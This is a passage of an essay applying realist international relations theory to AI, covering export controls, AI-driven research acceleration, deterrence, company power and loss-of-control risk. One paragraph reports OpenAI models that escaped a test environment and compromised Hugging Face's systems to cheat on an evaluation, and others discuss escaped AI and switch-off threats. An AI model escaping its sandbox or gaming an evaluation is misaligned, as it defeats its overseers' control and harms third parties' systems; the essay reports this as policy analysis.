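Walt's advice on China can be extended to AI as an argument for restraint, though he has not done this himself. If the United States tried to keep China permanently behind, it would make Chinese leaders fear for the future, which he thinks drives states to reckless bids. It would also have to press allies to enforce the controls at their own expense, using up goodwill it needs for balancing. And if the controls were evaded as widely as CoCom's were, it would do this harm for only a small delay. A restrained policy would protect military technology, supply allies on steady terms and not aim at lasting supremacy.

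The reply is that a country that fell behind in superintelligence might never catch up, whereas Napoleon's enemies lost battles for years and still won in the end. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* describes a version of this argument from the essay by Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Feldman. They argue that if superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate quickly, then with China racing at full speed the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". The case for tight controls is much weaker if AI progress is about to level off, which is the conclusion reflected in the Brookings article's title.

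If superintelligence is close and controls work, the reply is strong, because even a modest delay to China could be decisive. But the assumption that a delay could be decisive also makes tight controls more frightening to China. If a lost lead can't be regained, a Chinese government that sees itself falling behind has strong reason to act before it is too late, perhaps by attacking the facilities or supply chains on which the American lead depends. Walt warns about this kind of preventive war.

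## The case that AI changes more than realism allows

AI might upset realist expectations in four ways. A country that falls behind in AI might never catch up, AI might undermine deterrence, companies might be taking over powers that used to belong to states, and an AI that escaped human control might threaten every country at once. Most people who argue that AI changes a great deal were not writing about Walt, and he does not appear to have answered them, so a realist reply has to come from his theory or from other writers.

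### A lead that might never close

A lead in AI could widen because AI speeds up AI research. Segal writes that if this lets systems improve themselves rapidly, the United States and China could pull so far ahead that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union can never catch up. His argument is about the two countries' lead over everyone else, but the same process could also open a gap between them.

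In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the process as a loop in which better models do more research, and the added research produces better models. The key question is whether the loop can keep accelerating if computing power stays fixed. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a million extra AI researchers would achieve little if they were all waiting for chips. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he thinks a runaway acceleration is "far from inevitable".

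The best evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

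*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), also written for METR, uses data OpenAI published on 13 of its models. The data show how badly each model, after the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

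Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI improving AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, which would produce the same acceleration. The company had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and its president described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, makes a similar point about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from training models to reason, with Anthropic getting it later.

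Two broader indices of capability also show no break matching the one in OpenAI's data. METR has offered a hypothesis about why, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). I would conclude only that AI research has sped up and that AI is probably part of the reason.

Realists expect rivals to copy an advantage, and so far they have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 130 days for China's DeepSeek-R1, so it has not grown steadily. Mozilla's *The State of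 Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

A short gap may still matter if progress is fast. If AI now improves twice as fast as it used to, a rival three months behind trails by as much progress as once took six months. At the pace in OpenAI's recent data, the same gap would equal about 21 months of progress at the old rate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government in a crisis would presumably want its companies' best model, whether or not it was on sale.

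For now, this is an argument about the distribution of power. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects "AI bipolarity" rather than a winner-take-all race, according to *Colin Kahl on The Myth of the AI Race*, from What Comes Next with Mira Rapp-Hooper. Realists have long experience explaining a world with two leading powers. AI could change the international system itself if rivals began falling further behind the leader while progress kept accelerating, and if the leader could also disarm them.

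### Deterrence and war

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on missile submarines that are hard to detect and so could retaliate after a surprise attack. To disarm any of these countries, an enemy would have to find its submarines. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security experts, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. At that rate, a century's worth of progress would take a decade and be complete before the last of twelve planned American submarines had made its first deployment.

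This example only illustrates a possibility. When the paper appeared in February 2026, researchers were using AI to look for better superconductors, which would make sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

Pruet and colleagues also explain that the risk of preventive war, which Walt raises about China, depends on how AI progresses. If AI improves gradually, a country that is permanently behind loses more by attacking the leader's programme than by waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than a war. Even uncertainty about whether such a jump is near can make an attack look attractive.

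Secrecy could make this worse. AI might work out another country's technical secrets from basic science, without spies, while the research stayed hidden inside a data centre. A realist can accept this whole argument, because it depends on states fearing one another and having nobody to protect them. It is about how states compete, and if it is right, they would do more of what realists already expect.

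Weisiger doubts that even artificial general intelligence would make victory easy. A perfect intelligence cannot always outguess an enemy that deliberately varies its behaviour. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British, who could have cut off the German army if they had understood sooner where the main attack would come. Even if an AI found the best available plan, it would still be a gamble. Enemies also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have by using jamming and simple nets against drones.

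Military success may not bring political success either. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks AI could even make occupation harder, because people who suspect a message is AI propaganda may resist more strongly. That fits Walt's view that nationalism makes conquered peoples hard to rule.

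In arguing against a disarming strike, Weisiger assumes that hiding nuclear weapons remains easier than finding them, but the submarine example casts doubt on this. As long as the assumption holds, no lead in AI makes it safe to attack a nuclear power. If finding the weapons became easier than hiding them, an attacker would still have to find nearly every one, but the attempt would no longer be obviously irrational.

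The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence from combat. Segal reports that the American military used Claude to support its operations there. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

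AI can help an army attack much faster, but speed does not correct old information, and the army also runs out of missiles sooner. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) summarises an interview with Amy Zegart, a Stanford intelligence specialist, who argues that the capacity to make weapons may become a country's most credible signal of resolve. Iran was much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign against it is weak evidence about a war between great powers.

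### Companies that governments depend on

Governments paid for much of the research behind nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet, but not for most of AI. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

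According to Morgan, Zegart worries that companies, rather than governments, increasingly hold the expertise in frontier technology. This could leave the United States with blind spots and vulnerable to a technological "Pearl Harbor" by a rival such as China. On a Stanford Engineering podcast, she called for independent talent and computing power so that outside researchers could ask hard questions.

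METR's work at Anthropic shows why she might want that. METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but the redactions leave the public, and perhaps foreign governments, unsure how fast a strategically important technology is advancing.

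Companies can also use their position against states. Segal warns that they could set technical standards before governments do, or cut weaker countries off from models and computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. A small country might fear an American company for the same reasons it would fear the American government.

Realists can reply that companies have offices, data centres and staff on some state's territory, and no army to defend them. The history of the British East India Company offers some support. It had an army and governed much of India, but the British government took over its rule in 1858.

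A more recent test is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Segal sees as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. Washington could hurt Anthropic but still needed its product, Claude, which the military was using in Iran at the same time.

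The government would probably win an open confrontation with an AI company by force, but force is less useful for getting good work out of reluctant researchers or for discovering what a model can do before the company chooses to reveal it. Segal thinks China has an advantage because the Communist Party clearly controls the country's technology companies, even when their interests differ from its own.

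Company power therefore affects the distribution of power among states. In Walt's terms, American AI adds to the aggregate power of the United States only to the extent that the US government can use it. The system would change if companies no longer needed states to protect them. Segal thinks superintelligence could enable companies to seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons, but today's companies are far from independent of the countries they work in.

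### A danger to every state at once

The political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, argued that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI had changed the material conditions of world politics. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, explains Sears's idea of "survival interdependence", meaning that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not states recognise it. Sears thought that treating these dangers as national security matters could make them worse. He proposed a separate goal of "existential security", meaning the survival of humanity.

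If Sears is right, a government that builds a dangerous AI to protect itself from a rival may endanger both countries. Some prominent people in AI put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% or more. Gunitsky, who served on Sears's dissertation committee, takes the danger seriously but warns that such figures are measures of personal confidence, because there are no past cases to calculate odds from.

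Gunitsky also doubts that nuclear deterrence is a good guide. States deter each other because each has cities, people and industry to lose, and an AI has none of these. Humans could threaten to switch it off, but the threat would work only on an AI that anticipated punishment and valued its continued existence. He gives the example of OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation.

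Gunitsky thinks the relationship between a government and its army is a better comparison. An army strong enough to defend a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide up the command, which makes their armies worse at fighting other states. Safety measures for AI similarly work by limiting what it can do. A government might therefore understand the danger and still loosen its safety measures, for fear that a rival would do so first.

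Walt's theory allows enemies to unite against a greater threat, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany. An escaped AI might likewise bring Washington and Beijing together. Until it escapes, however, it belongs to one of them, and the other sees it as part of its rival's power. Gunitsky notes that in September 2026 China's state security minister warned that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from test environments, a danger the United States shares.

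The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting hosted by the French president on 9 November 2026, gives some indication of how far states have acted on a common interest. It lists loss of control among the risks its signatories want to manage. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training, and the signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six, perhaps because the declaration was open to later signatories.

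Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said it was too weak. The signatories went no further on international arrangements than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

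This only modestly supports the realist view that a shared danger does not by itself produce cooperation, because a government might refuse to sign over the forum or the wording and still worry about losing control of AI. An agreement that let the United States and China inspect each other's most advanced AI work would be stronger evidence for Sears. Even that would be cooperation under anarchy, like other treaties. The system itself would change if an AI took power away from states altogether.

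Companies are also discussing limits of their own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that each company commit not to pass certain levels of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan thinks developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, though he sees drawbacks in the proposed measure. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers could match their current public models in about three months. Such quick copying reassures realists about the balance of power, but it also means that the United States would soon lose its lead in a pause unless China paused too.
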